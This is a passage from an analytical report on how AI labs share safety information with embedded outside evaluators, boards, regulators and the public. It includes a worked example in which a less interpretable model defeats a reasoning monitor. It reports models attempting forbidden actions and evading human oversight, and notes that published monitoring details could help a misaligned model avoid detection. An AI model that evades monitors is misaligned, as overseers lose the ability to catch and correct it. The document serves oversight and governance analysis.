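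The terms differ a good deal. Сизов (2026) quotes Anthropic's conditions in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides what falls within the categories it can redact. For OpenAI, the details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and company statements quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

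| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Laptops, offices and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
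| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | No interviews announced |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
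| Freedom to publish | No company veto; METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Can't publish what employees said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it independently | Can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to public oversight.

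Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, similarly complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

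Pre-approval makes hazards harder to find, because an evaluator often learns what to ask from a chance remark by someone who was not on any approved list. Requiring formal confirmation is easier to defend, because one employee's casual remark may be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which remarks reach the public. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

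The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because outsiders have no other way to study those models. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the executives will see them.

### Redactions in practice

Anthropic's written terms look better, but its right to redact has already proved important. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's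 models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, the company could remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. The work had begun in August, which may explain the difference.

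METR freely published its main conclusions about risk and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. That matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. In the letter *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4 because the missing material could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from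 a committee that can read it in private.

Byrne's argument is sound if the committee can keep the report secret. A few named members with secure access could check METR's reasoning with far less risk than publishing the report, much as a few members of Congress learned about the Manhattan Project. But they would need expert help, and each expert would slightly increase the risk of a leak.

Some critics doubt that evaluators can be a real check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

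Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish or leave. That is a weaker power, though still useful if the company cares about its reputation. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

Embedded evaluators also give thieves another target. METR (2026) reported two incidents from earlier in the year in an August security update. Attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and later someone probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information but called both near-misses. Keeping evaluators on company laptops in company offices, as Anthropic does, reduces this risk because fewer secrets leave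 its offices.

### What labs could disclose about internal models

Evaluators can examine only the companies that invite them. Charnock and colleagues propose that every frontier lab regularly disclose certain facts about the models it uses for important internal work, such as AI research or maintaining its computer systems. The proposal covers models also sold to the public, because a public model can do just as much damage if it has access to a lab's training process.

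They sort these facts into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models compare with public ones, including scores on tests of AI research skills
- **Use:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- **Safeguards:** what monitoring exists, how the lab has tested it, and how easy the models are to monitor
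- **Governance:** which uses the lab forbids, who has access, and how it responds to incidents

Labs would publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders under an NDA. They would report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Some of this would add little to what labs must already do. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify which facts to disclose.

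The risks of disclosure vary by item. If a lab reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals may feel pressure to do the same. A detailed description of its monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues think that summaries and delays can manage most of these risks. Nobody has tested that claim yet, and removing enough detail to make a summary safe may leave too little for it to be useful.

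Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that disclosing specific risks, incidents and safeguards is "necessary, but not sufficient", because the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research.

### A worked example: a model that is harder to monitor

Suppose a lab discovers a training method that makes a model more capable but its written reasoning harder to interpret. Ten engineers know the method. Another team runs a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and raises an alarm when the model plans something forbidden.

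The old model tried something forbidden 20 times a week, and the monitor caught 90 percent of these attempts, for 18 alarms and two misses. The new model tries just as often, but the monitor catches only 45 percent, for nine alarms and 11 misses. The monitoring team sees the alarms fall by half. If nobody has told them about the new method, they may well conclude that the model is behaving better.

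The table traces who would learn about the problem under strict compartments and under rules that combine the options above.

| Person or group | Strict compartments | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | Knows the method, but may never see the alarms | Must report any change that could affect monitoring |
| Monitoring team | Sees fewer alarms and doesn't know why | Learns which model is affected and retests the monitor on planted examples |
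| Other teams using the model | Learn that it scores better | Read an incident report that leaves out the method |
| Reviewer with access to all projects | No such person | Sees the method and the alarms |
| Executives | Hear about the gain in performance | Hear about the gain, the 11 misses and an assigned critic's case for delay |
| Outside evaluators | Learn of it only if they ask the right person | Test the model and learn enough about the method to judge the cause |
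| Board's safety committee | Receives a general summary | Receives the full finding |
| Public | Learns nothing | Sees a lower monitorability score and a short explanation |

Under the revised rules, the ten engineers, the reviewer, the critic and perhaps three evaluators know the full method. With the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a leak per person, the yearly risk of a leak rises from about 1.0 to 1.5 percent. Everyone else learns only the method's effect. A competitor who reads the public score might guess that the lab has a new method, but would not know what it is. The lab should also avoid publishing which behavior the monitor misses, because later models could learn this from their training data.

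Companies can disclose this kind of problem and still sell a product. When OpenAI launched a new model, it said the model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight and that making models easier to monitor remains a research priority, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

Under the revised rules, the executives could still read about the 11 misses and decide that the performance gain justifies going ahead, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did when employees warned them about poor monitoring. But they could no longer say that nobody had told them, and the board's committee would have the same facts. The rules also depend on the training team to recognize that its method might affect monitoring. In case the team fails to do so, the lab could retest the monitor after every major training change, even if nobody reports a problem.

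### The options compared

| Option | Evidence that it helps | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sort information by the harm its disclosure would do | Plausible; OpenAI has published failures without giving away its methods | Incident reports may hint at a method |
| Reviewers who can see across compartments | Individual cases, including Oak Ridge and a METR test at Anthropic | One person could leak everything |
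| Named recipients for concerns | Mixed record in intelligence agencies | A few more people with broad access |
| Written rules on sharing with evaluators | No direct tests | Staff may share something the rules failed to list |
| Assigned dissent | Experiments, which favor people who really disagree | Almost none if the critic already has access |
| Expiry dates | No direct tests; facts released late may change few minds | Some methods stay valuable after the date |
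| Counselors with access to secrets | None for hazard judgments; may help a few people greatly | One or two more people who may hear secrets |
| Stated reasons for each restriction | Suggestive cases at Los Alamos and Chernobyl | The reason may reveal part of the secret |
| Embedded evaluators | Some useful findings so far; redactions make them hard to check | Evaluators become targets for theft |
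| Regular disclosure about internal models | Proposals only | Rivals learn how fast a lab is moving |
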